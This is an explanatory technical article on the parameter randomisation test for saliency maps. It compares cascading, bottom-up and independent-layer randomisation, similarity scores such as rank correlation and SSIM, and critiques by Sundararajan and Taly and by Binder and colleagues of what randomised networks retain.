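# Cascading and independent layer randomisation in tests of saliency maps, and the information that random networks keep

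## What the randomisation test compares, and the two ways of randomising

A saliency map gives each element of an input a score meant to show how much that element mattered to a model's output. Many papers call it an attribution map. For a neural network that classifies photographs, the elements are pixels, and the map is usually a heatmap over the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes one practical use, in which a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to predict a medical condition.

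Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has the correct map to compare them with. If the network relies on a stain in the corner of the scan, a good map highlights the stain, and a map that highlights the organ is wrong even though it looks more convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a more modest check, the parameter randomisation test. The test computes a trained network's saliency map for some input, replaces some or all of the learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again with the same method, and compares the two maps. Whatever the network learned is in its weights, so a map that stays exactly the same after all of them are replaced cannot have depended on what the network learned.

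That inference is sound. Most of the argument over the test concerns cases in which only some of the weights have been randomised and the maps are somewhat alike. Judging those cases requires knowing what is left in the network at each stage.

### Networks and saliency methods

A network of L layers computes a composition of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁. Layer f₁ takes the input x, f₂ takes the result of f₁, and so on up to f_L, which gives a score for each class. The input end is called the bottom and the output end the top. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the products, and applies a non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer passes on are its activations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

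A saliency method takes an input and a model and returns a map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as S(x; M), which shows that the map may depend on the model M as well as the image x. Most of the literature on the test is about six methods.

The gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input element, ∂f/∂x_i. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified it by approximating the network near one image with a linear function, whose coefficients serve as importance scores. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input element. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline b, usually a black image for image inputs, to the input x. It then multiplies each element's average by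 that element's difference from the baseline: (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

The other three methods change how the signal travels back through the layers, or where it stops. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero each time the signal passes back through a ReLU. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map, adds the maps together, weighted by these averages, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it. The basic rule divides the share in proportion to what each of those neurons contributed. LRP has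 many variants, which differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. One of them, ε-LRP, gives the same map as gradient × input on ReLU networks without bias terms.

Adebayo and colleagues use two extreme cases to show why a saliency map should depend on the model's weights. The first is a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. The second is an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. It uses no model or training data, yet its output can look strikingly like some saliency maps, and because objects have edges, it often marks the object that the network has named. A viewer could easily mistake its output for an explanation, but it would be useless for debugging because it would be the same for a working network and a broken one. The randomisation test is designed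 to detect this fault, called insensitivity, in which a map does not depend on the model's learned weights.

Strictly, a good map should depend on the function the weights compute, not on the weights themselves, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the map should then stay the same too, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Drawing random weights usually changes the function drastically, so the test can use a change in the weights as a proxy for a change in the function. Much of the later criticism starts from cases where the function does not change drastically.

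### Scoring the likeness of two maps

Comparing maps by eye is unreliable, so experimenters compute a similarity score for each pair. The most common is the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the elements of each map by saliency value and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Experimenters rank either the signed values or their absolute values. The choice matters because absolute values don't show whether an element counted for or against the class.

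The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from work on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and, for windows A and B at the same place, computes

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the mean within the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. A further score compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction in which brightness changes in each patch; two maps that trace the same outlines get a high HOG correlation even where their values differ.

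To find what score to expect by chance, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with masks of pure Gaussian noise. The average scores for HOG, SSIM and both versions of Spearman were all within 0.002 of zero. A score of 0.3 is therefore some way above chance, even if it looks low.

The scores can also contradict one another. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) uses four measures to compare maps from before and after every weight in a network is re-drawn. For its built-in explanation method, the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two maps as vectors, was 0.963, nearly perfect agreement. But the rank correlation for the same maps was −0.163, and the highest-scoring tenth of elements overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper attributes the high cosine to the smoothness of the maps. For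 example, the nearly uniform vectors (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.995 but opposite rankings.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the covariance term in SSIM vanishes when either map is uncorrelated noise. A method that returned new random noise every time would therefore get a low similarity score, close to the best possible result on this test. The test can catch a method whose maps fail to change, but a change in the map is no evidence that the original map was right.

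### Which layers stay trained

Adebayo and colleagues randomised in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, randomising the weights of one layer after another and leaving each layer random. The cascade can also run upwards from the input, which is called bottom-up randomisation. Independent-layer randomisation randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. The procedures differ in which layers still have trained weights when they reach layer l.

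| Procedure | Random at layer l | Still trained | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading (top-down) | l to L | 1 to l − 1 | every layer random |
| Bottom-up | 1 to l | l + 1 to L | every layer random |
| Independent-layer | l alone | all the others | one layer random |

In a five-layer network, when cascading randomisation reaches layer 3, layers 3, 4 and 5 are random, and trained layers 1 and 2 still process the image. Independent-layer randomisation of layer 3 leaves layers 1, 2, 4 and 5 trained. The two procedures produce the same kind of network at layer 5, the top, where only that layer is random, but they differ from layer 4 down. From there, a change in the saliency map along the cascade reflects all the layers randomised so far, while a change under independent-layer randomisation comes from one layer. Adebayo and colleagues said they ran the independent version to isolate single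 layers in this way.

In a network with more than one layer, a cascade in either direction ends with random weights in every layer, which is called full randomisation, but independent-layer randomisation never reaches that state. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) define the test for the cascade as the similarity between the original map and the map of the network randomised down to layer l. They attribute to Adebayo and colleagues the view that the faster this similarity falls, the more faithful the method is.

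In current practice, "we ran the randomisation test" can mean any of these. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, offers top-down, bottom-up and independent modes, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports all three. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) goes straight to full randomisation. Its maps look rather like the output of an edge detector, and it uses the test to try to rule out that its method only detects edges. Over 100 ImageNet images, the Pearson correlation between the trained network's maps and the fully random network's maps was 0.278. According to DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric*, the Xplique toolkit runs a cascade but by default stops after the top quarter of the layers. A high score from that default does not mean the same as a high score at full randomisation, because three-quarters of the layers are still trained.

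### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons with ReLUs, one output, and no bias terms. The first hidden neuron has incoming weights (2, 0) and the second has (1, 0). The output weights are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons compute 2 and 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is 3.

The gradient is the sum of each active neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its output weight: 1 × (2, 0) + 1 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). The first input therefore scores 3 and the second scores 0. Both hidden neurons have a weight of zero on the second input, so nothing from it gets past the first layer. Gradient × input gives the same map because both inputs equal 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give this map, because the same ReLUs stay active all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

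Both procedures re-draw the output weights when they treat the top layer. If the draw is (−0.5, 1.2), the gradient becomes −0.5 × (2, 0) + 1.2 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 0). The first score is now much smaller, and the second is still zero. The second score would be zero for any draw, because output weights (p, q) give the map (2p + q, 0). The half-random network still does not depend on its second input, so the zero is not a defect of the method. Sundararajan and colleagues have an axiom, Sensitivity(b), that requires a score of zero for such an input.

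In this example, the same method on the same network can fail or pass the test depending on whether the similarity score uses absolute or signed values. With two elements, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1. With absolute values, the first input ranks higher in practically every draw, so the score is almost always 1, the worst possible result. With signed values, 2p + q is negative in half of all draws from a distribution centred on zero, which reverses the order. The score then averages 0 over many draws, and the method passes.

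Next, we restore the trained output weights and re-draw only the first layer, with rows (0.3, −0.8) and (0.9, 0.4). This is independent-layer randomisation of layer 1, and a top-down cascade never produces this state. The hidden neurons now compute −0.5 and 1.3. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the second neuron contributes to the gradient, which is 1 × (0.9, 0.4) = (0.9, 0.4). The second input has a nonzero score for the first time, because the re-draw replaced the zero weights that had excluded it.

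The cascade's second and last step uses the random draw for both layers, so the network is fully randomised. The gradient is 1.2 × (0.9, 0.4) = (1.08, 0.48).

| Layers re-drawn | Output | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Output layer | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| First layer | 1.3 | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Both | 1.56 | (1.08, 0.48) | (1.08, 0.48) |

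Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient in only one row. When the output weights are (−0.5, 1.2), it discards the negative signal and keeps 1.2 × (1, 0), so its map stays closer to the original than the gradient's map does. It can never make the first score negative here, because the trained first layer has no negative weights.

In the bottom row, no trained weights remain, and this network's gradient depends on its weights as directly as a map can. Yet the fully random map ranks the two inputs in the same order as the trained one, so their rank correlation is 1, and its cosine similarity with (3, 0) is 0.91. This is due to chance, and another random draw could as easily have ranked the second input first. Chance agreement mostly cancels out on photographs, which have many thousands of pixels, when results are averaged over many images. A similarity that persists on real images therefore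 needs another explanation.

### Three reasons why two maps can look alike

One explanation for a map that barely changes after randomisation is that the method hardly uses the network's weights, just as an edge detector uses none. The test is meant to detect this insensitivity. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation was insensitive in this way, since its maps barely changed in their experiments.

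Another is that the randomised model has retained function, meaning that part of the trained model's computation has survived and a faithful map ought to show it. Binder and colleagues write a partly randomised network as g(φ(x), θ_R), where φ stands for the trained layers below and θ_R for the random weights above. In the small network, φ is the first layer, which discards the second input before any random weights are applied. On photographs the effect is more gradual. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a cascade in which the shape of the object fades from the map before the edges do, and attributes this to the layers responsible for edges staying intact until late in the sequence. A skip connection, which copies a block's input and adds it to the block's output, can have a similar effect when a single layer is random, because the copy bypasses that layer. Retained function can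 also be measured without a saliency map. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) randomises one layer and records how much the network's output probabilities change.

The last reason applies even when no trained layer is left. The input's own structure can appear in the map whatever weights the network has. With gradient × input, for example, the small network's second score for the input (1, 0) is 0 under any weights, because the method multiplies by the input. When the input is a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero for the same reason, so the digit's outline appears in the maps of both the trained and the random network. This can happen even if the method is sensitive to the weights, since the scores inside the outline may change completely, including their signs. Yona and Greenfeld add that the likeness may even be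 correct. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network that represents its input well could reasonably highlight it too.

The test is confounded in the sense that we can't tell from a high similarity score which of these causes produced it. Yona and Greenfeld use the word more narrowly, for the influence of the task, which determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. Their case also fits the wider meaning, because a high score still doesn't show whether the saliency method is at fault.

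*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases from photographs, shows how easily the causes can be confused. It used a top-down cascade on 40 images to test SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. The rank correlation with the original map was 0.75 with the classifier layer randomised and 0.81 with the block beneath it randomised as well. It dropped to 0.32 after the next group of layers and to 0.26 at full randomisation. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of its map. But that structure would still have been present at full randomisation, when the score had fallen by about two-thirds. The high scores all come from steps where most of the network was still trained, so retained function explains them at least as well. Only the remaining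 0.26 has to come from the method or the image.

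## Running both procedures: what the original experiments found

Adebayo and colleagues ran both procedures on three kinds of image classifier. The largest was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer of ten units. It reached a test accuracy of 99.2%. The other was a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and it reached 98.7%.

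### How they ran the test

Inception v3 has too many layers to randomise one by one, so Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 steps, most of which covered a block of filters of different sizes. In each block they randomised the biases and batch-normalisation variables as well as the filter weights. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using values fitted during training, so keeping those variables would have preserved some of what the network learned in a supposedly random layer.

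Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its extremes cut off. For the small convolutional network, the distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. They repeated the tests with a uniform distribution and got the same results, so their findings don't depend on using a normal distribution.

The original experiments scored each pair of maps with the signed and the absolute rank correlation. On ImageNet they added SSIM and the HOG correlation, which suit natural photographs better than the artificial, mostly blank images in MNIST. They also compared random noise with maps from methods other than the gradient. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input scored within 0.005 of zero against Gaussian noise on all four measures. Two noise masks compared with each other also scored close to zero, except that the HOG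 correlation was 0.078 when the noise was uniform.

This calibration is of limited use for a random network, because the network's maps can carry the structure of the image. Two maps of the same image can therefore score well above zero even if the gradients behind them are unrelated. On MNIST this effect was very large.

### What the cascade did to each method

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade moved down, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, element by element.

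Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. They computed a map for one X-ray, replaced all the network's weights with random ones, and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the second network had learned nothing about bones or age.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks were randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation reflected this likeness, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3, the signed curves for these two methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed. All three methods are equally sensitive by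 that score, so the doubt about integrated gradients and gradient × input comes entirely from the other scores and from how the maps look.

The scores also conflict for Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve is at the top of the plot, next to the curves of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is how SSIM treats blank areas. If both maps are zero throughout a window, the means, variances and covariance are all zero, and the formula reduces to C₁/C₁ × C₂/C₂ = 1. Grad-CAM sets every region with a negative sum to zero, so two of its maps can highlight different places and still share large blank areas.

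### Why signed and absolute scores disagree

Researchers had already disputed the difference between signed and absolute scores before *Sanity Checks* came out. Earlier in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues presented a first version of the experiments in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They concluded that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both to the eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that, at least for integrated gradients on MNIST, this finding came from taking absolute values and from counting pixels that integrated gradients sets to zero for any network.

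The zeros come from the black baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. When the scores are absolute values, all these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the correlation between the maps.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the scores of the remaining pixels are unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the zero pixels all have the rank p/2, and the others spread evenly from p to 1, with an average of (1 + p)/2. The averages of the two groups are 1/2 apart in both maps, which gives the rankings a covariance of p(1 − p)/4. Each ranking has a variance of p(1 − p)/4 + (1 − p)³/12. The rank correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, which simplifies to

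ρ = 3p / (1 + p + p²).

For p = 0.5 this is 0.86, in line with a simulation in which Sundararajan and Taly found a value above 0.8. For p = 0.8 it is 0.98. On a typical digit, then, two maps with nothing in common inside the digit score 0.98 and identical maps score 1, so the absolute rank correlation over all pixels barely distinguishes a changed map from an unchanged one.

Signed scores don't have this problem, because their zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores. If both signs are equally common, the zero pixels and the other pixels have the same average rank, so the covariance disappears and unrelated maps score 0.

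Sundararajan and Taly ran the cascade on the small convolutional network and averaged the results over 50 digits. The signed correlation fell to 0. The absolute correlation, computed over the nonzero pixels alone, dropped sharply when the output layer became random, then levelled off at about 0.4 because integrated gradients still multiplies the gradients by each pixel's brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.9 will usually have a larger absolute score than a pixel of brightness 0.1, whatever the gradients are. To check this, they multiplied digits by random vectors instead of gradients, and the maps had an average correlation of 0.424. The cascade had therefore reached the lowest value possible with this method and score.

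They found the same problem in the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of a figure 8 switched from counting for the class to counting against it as the cascade progressed. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed. A heatmap of absolute values hides both changes. The sum of the scores, which completeness ties to the class score, also approached zero as the weights became random. Scaling each map to a fixed range, as Adebayo and colleagues did, removes this difference.

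The reply disproves the claim that integrated gradients is insensitive to the weights of this network but, as Sundararajan and Taly said, it doesn't show that the maps are right. Adebayo and colleagues reported both kinds of rank correlation in *Sanity Checks* and shifted their criticism to visual inspection, arguing that a person looking at the heatmaps can't tell a trained network from a random one. That criticism still holds for anyone who uses absolute-value heatmaps, because those heatmaps don't show the sign.

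Signed scores can mislead in the other direction. In the two-input network, the average correlation was 0 only because half of all draws reversed the signs of the whole map. An average near 0 can mean that the maps are unrelated, or that half of them match the original and half are its negative. The two cases can be distinguished by the spread of the individual correlations, which would all be near 0 if the maps were unrelated and near 1 or −1 otherwise.

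### Whether the two procedures agree

Adebayo and colleagues observed "a correspondence" between the results of cascading and independent layer randomisation. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomised. Gradient × input and integrated gradients maps again kept the visible structure of the image.

They didn't measure this correspondence, and the evidence for it is uneven. For Inception v3, the appendix illustrates independent-layer randomisation with maps of a single photograph, of corn. For both small networks, the appendix plots similarity scores, but only on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues partly filled this gap in the workshop paper, where they plotted the rank correlation for Inception v3 with each block randomised independently, averaged over 200 photographs from ten classes. But their text discusses only the cascade, and the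 rank correlation ignored signs.

Some of the agreement on MNIST was also inevitable. The two procedures are identical at the top layer, and the small convolutional network has only four layers with weights. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the black background also keeps the absolute rank correlation near 1 under both procedures, and would do so even if the maps changed completely inside the digit. Only the signed curves are therefore informative for these two methods.

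Where the agreement between the two procedures is real, its meaning depends on whether a method's maps change. The signed correlation for the gradient was already near zero after the first steps of the cascade, so the later steps could reveal little about the lower layers. If the map also changes when a lower layer is randomised on its own, then it depends on that layer's weights too, and the method is not responding only to the top of the network.

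For guided backpropagation, the last step of the cascade is the more important evidence. No trained layer remains, so function retained from training can't explain why the map looks the same. Independent-layer randomisation couldn't have established this alone, but it does rule out that the map depends on one particular layer when the others are intact. Together, the results mean that either the method is insensitive to the weights or the input's structure dominates its maps.

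Agreement between the procedures can't separate those two, because both feed the network the same image and apply the same method to it. Anything the image contributes to the map is therefore present in both. Adebayo and colleagues showed that several methods act like edge detectors on a network with a single random convolutional layer. Both procedures also use the same trained models and test images, so they share the confounding that Yona and Greenfeld attribute to the choice of task.

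### Later tests with one or both procedures

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the image's contribution from gradient × input. Their method, competitive gradient × input, computes a map for every class and compares the maps pixel by pixel. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero, such as a score of 0.6 for the chosen class at a pixel where another class scores 0.9.

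They ran both procedures on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With plain gradient × input, the bird in the photograph remained visible in the maps when any single layer was randomised, and also after several blocks of the cascade. The competitive maps were almost blank when any single layer was randomised and from the first step of the cascade. Adding the same competition to LRP on the similar VGG-16 removed much of the bird from its maps in the cascade. The evidence consists of pictures of a bird, without similarity scores.

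Gupta and Arora explain the blank maps with a probability argument. In a random network no class has an advantage, so each of k classes has a 1/k chance of giving a pixel its highest score. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the chosen class does so at one pixel in a thousand, or about two if we also count pixels where it has the lowest negative score. In a trained network the predicted class scores well above the others, and because the pixel scores add up to roughly the class score, it has the highest score at many more pixels.

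This makes the method sensitive to the weights, but only in a limited way. The surviving pixels keep the scores that gradient × input gave them, and the map goes blank because the chosen class no longer has an advantage over the others. The method would pass both procedures just as easily if many pixels in the trained network's map had misleading scores but still won the competition.

In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) also ran both procedures on VGG-19, but with a larger sample, averaging the cascade's rank correlation over 50,000 ImageNet images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran only the top-down cascade, on a network designed to produce its own saliency maps. The absolute rank and Pearson correlations dropped when they randomised the classification layer, then levelled off at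 low values. They took this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model really sees, but a change in the map can't prove that. The plateau also doesn't show how much the maps depend on each lower layer, which independent-layer randomisation could have tested.

The two procedures gave clearly different results in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*. The paper's method shows which parts of a picture make a network place it near to or far from a second picture. It covers random parts of the first picture, runs each covered version through the network, and measures the distance between that output and the output for the second picture. It then adds up the masks with the largest distances and subtracts those with the smallest. The method doesn't use gradients, so the weights can affect the map only through the network's output.

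The test used VGG16, 1,000 masks, and a picture of a bee compared with one of a fly. It shuffled the existing weights of each layer instead of drawing new ones, so the values stayed the same but their positions changed. The rank correlations with the original map were as follows.

| Rows of the original table | Top-down | Bottom-up | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −0.10 to 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
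| 4 to 15 | −0.27 to 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.17 | 0.32 to 0.92 |
| 16 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Average of all 16 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that correlations are low in all three modes after the first layer is shuffled, and that the maps therefore depend strongly on the model. The two cascades and the first row fit this conclusion. But twelve of the sixteen independent scores are 0.32 or higher, and with one layer shuffled the map had a correlation of 0.92 with the original.

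The high scores under independent randomisation most plausibly come from the fifteen layers that were still trained. If the method were insensitive, or if its map mostly reflected the picture, the map would have stayed similar in the cascades too, but both cascades removed the likeness.

This is only one pair of pictures, and the scores depend on the particular shuffle. If the rows follow the order of randomisation, as the paper's discussion suggests, every layer is random in the last row of both cascades, yet the scores there are −0.22 and 0.02. A difference of 0.2 between two rows may therefore come from the shuffle alone, but the shuffle cannot explain the 0.92, which is much too far from the cascades' scores.

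## What a top-down cascade leaves intact

Guided backpropagation and LRP score worse than the plain gradient in the cascade test, but Binder and colleagues found that the ranking reverses in occlusion tests. An occlusion test alters the image rather than the trained network. The experimenter covers the regions with the highest saliency scores, one after another, and records how far the network's confidence in the class falls. The confidence should fall quickly if those are the regions the network uses.

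Binder and colleagues ran both tests on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) with 1,000 photographs. According to the supplement to their paper, they covered the 30 highest-scoring regions with the matching patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. This removes texture but keeps the colours. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The LRP variants also beat the gradient methods on 5,000 images from MSCOCO, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object.

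The occlusion test also has faults. Binder and colleagues concede that a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network was trained on, and that covering regions in a different way would give different results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point to a stricter version called ROAR, in which the experimenter removes the high-scoring pixels and then retrains the network from scratch. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on ROAR, and both did worse than a random baseline. The occlusion results therefore give reason to doubt the cascade's ranking, but they don't establish the opposite ranking.

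Binder and colleagues argue that the cascade's similarity scores favour noisy maps and that the network retains some of its function during the cascade. The retained function is the main reason for calling the cascade confounded.

### Inputs that the trained layers ignore

In the notation g(φ(x), θ_R), φ is trained and g is random. Suppose changing some input element x_i never changes φ(x). Then the network's output can't depend on x_i, whether g is trained or random. A faithful method should give x_i a score of zero in all these networks, as the gradient did for the second input of the two-layer example.

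Trained layers seldom ignore a pixel of a photograph completely, so the argument also has to work for weak responses. For the gradient, the chain rule supplies what is missing. The derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the dot product of two vectors, the gradient of g and the response ∂φ/∂x_i, so

|∂f/∂x_i| ≤ ‖∇g‖ · ‖∂φ/∂x_i‖.

The factor ‖∇g‖ is the same for every pixel, so a pixel to which φ responds weakly has a low upper bound on its score, whatever weights g has. A strong response raises this bound, but the score can still be low.

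If g is a single linear layer with normal random weights of standard deviation σ, the score of pixel i is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖∂φ/∂x_i‖. The trained layers determine how large the score is likely to be, but it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Absolute scores should therefore stay somewhat similar to the original ones after the top layer is randomised, even if signed scores become unrelated. This fits Binder and colleagues' remark that the problem is worst when experimenters compare absolute scores.

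Binder and colleagues illustrated the argument with a pretrained VGG-16. They kept the network trained up to layer 12, randomised everything above it, and drew LRP maps for three photographs, labelled tench (a fish), golf ball and church. They repeated the randomisation with five seeds. Three-quarters of the network stayed trained if the layer numbering includes only layers with weights, but only about a third if it also includes ReLUs and pooling steps, as the software's numbering does.

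Much of the structure in the maps survived all five draws. Facial features, a hat, the outline of the fish, the contours of fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole stood out before and after randomisation. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass had little relevance in either case. To find out where this pattern came from, Binder and colleagues also applied LRP to the output of φ, explaining the sum of the activations at layer 12. Uniform surfaces such as the lake and the grass had low relevance there too, even without any random layers.

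These pictures are consistent with the argument, but they are weak evidence for it because they cover only three photographs and are compared by eye. The experiment also relies on LRP, one of the methods whose reliability is in question. If LRP mostly ignored the upper layers of every network, its maps would change just as little after randomisation, and they would also resemble the map of φ's output.

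### Strong activations under a random layer

The ceiling explains why low scores stay low. To explain why the bright parts of a map stay bright, Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about a single neuron that receives φ's activations through random weights. It compares a set L of large activations with a set S of small ones. The activations are all non-negative, and every member of L is at least K times as large as every member of S. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. The large activations contribute a total of C_L = Σ w_l x_l to the neuron, and the small ones contribute a total of C_S. The theorem puts an upper limit on how often C_S overtakes C_L.

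Both totals are sums of independent normal variables, so they are normal too, with mean 0 and variances proportional to the sums of the squared activations. The ratio of two such variables, C_S/C_L, follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its scale is r = √(Σ x_s² / Σ x_l²), and the probability that the ratio is 1 or more is 1/2 − arctan(1/r)/π. Every small activation is at most 1/K of the smallest large one, so r can't exceed γ/K, where γ = √(|S|/|L|) depends only on how many activations each set has. This gives

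P(C_S ≥ C_L, given C_L > 0) ≤ 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π.

The published theorem misstates the condition C_L > 0. It gives this probability for the joint event 0 < C_L ≤ C_S, but the ratio is also at least 1 when both totals are negative and C_S is further below zero. By symmetry the two cases are equally likely, so the joint event has only half the stated probability. Conditioning on C_L > 0, which holds in half of all draws, restores the full formula. The proof in the supplement does condition on C_L > 0, but it derives an upper bound, whereas the theorem gives an exact value. Neither error affects the argument, which needs only an upper bound on the conditional probability.

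The table gives the limits for K = 5. Its last column compares average contributions per activation instead of totals.

| Small activations per large one | γ | Totals, given C_L > 0 | Totals, joint event | Averages, given C_L > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 12.1% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 35.2% | 17.6% | 0.6% |

When the two sets are the same size, the small activations' total exceeds the large ones' in at most about 6% of the draws in which C_L is positive. With a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, this upper bound rises to 35%, and the theorem no longer gives much reason to expect the large ones to dominate. Once there are K² = 25 small activations for each large one, the squares of the two sets can add up to the same sum, so the small set's total can vary as much as the large set's.

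Binder and colleagues show that γ becomes its reciprocal, √(|L|/|S|), when averages replace totals, with each total divided by the number of activations in its set. A larger number of small activations then makes overtaking less likely. They relate this version to two regions of a heatmap with the same average colour intensity per pixel. It is probably more useful for describing what a viewer sees. The lake in the fishing photograph may cover most of the image and collect a fair amount of relevance in total, but it will still look dim if that relevance is spread over thousands of pixels.

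The supplement also estimates the limit for real activations. For each layer of the three trained classifiers, Binder and colleagues compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations with groups of the lowest activations, up to the bottom half, and found low probabilities. Most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have at least 30% of their activations at exactly zero, and a zero contributes nothing whatever the weights. But the estimates use at most ten small activations for each large one, and they leave out the activations between the two groups, which make up 45% of the total when the top 5% is compared with the bottom half.

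### From activations to saliency maps

The theorem is about the forward pass, which doesn't depend on the saliency method. To draw conclusions about the maps, Binder and colleagues add a monotonicity condition. If two inputs feed the same neuron and no other, the one that makes the larger positive contribution must get at least as large an absolute score. They prove that this condition holds for gradient × input, one family of LRP rules, and Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

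This list excludes the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. At a linear layer, the gradient with respect to an activation is its weight, so when the weights are random, an activation of 10 and an activation of 1 have the same distribution of scores. Guided backpropagation works the same way for active neurons, except that it discards negative values. Large activations therefore can't explain, through this mechanism, why guided backpropagation maps change so little. The explanation is incomplete, because guided backpropagation was one of the methods whose results first needed explaining.

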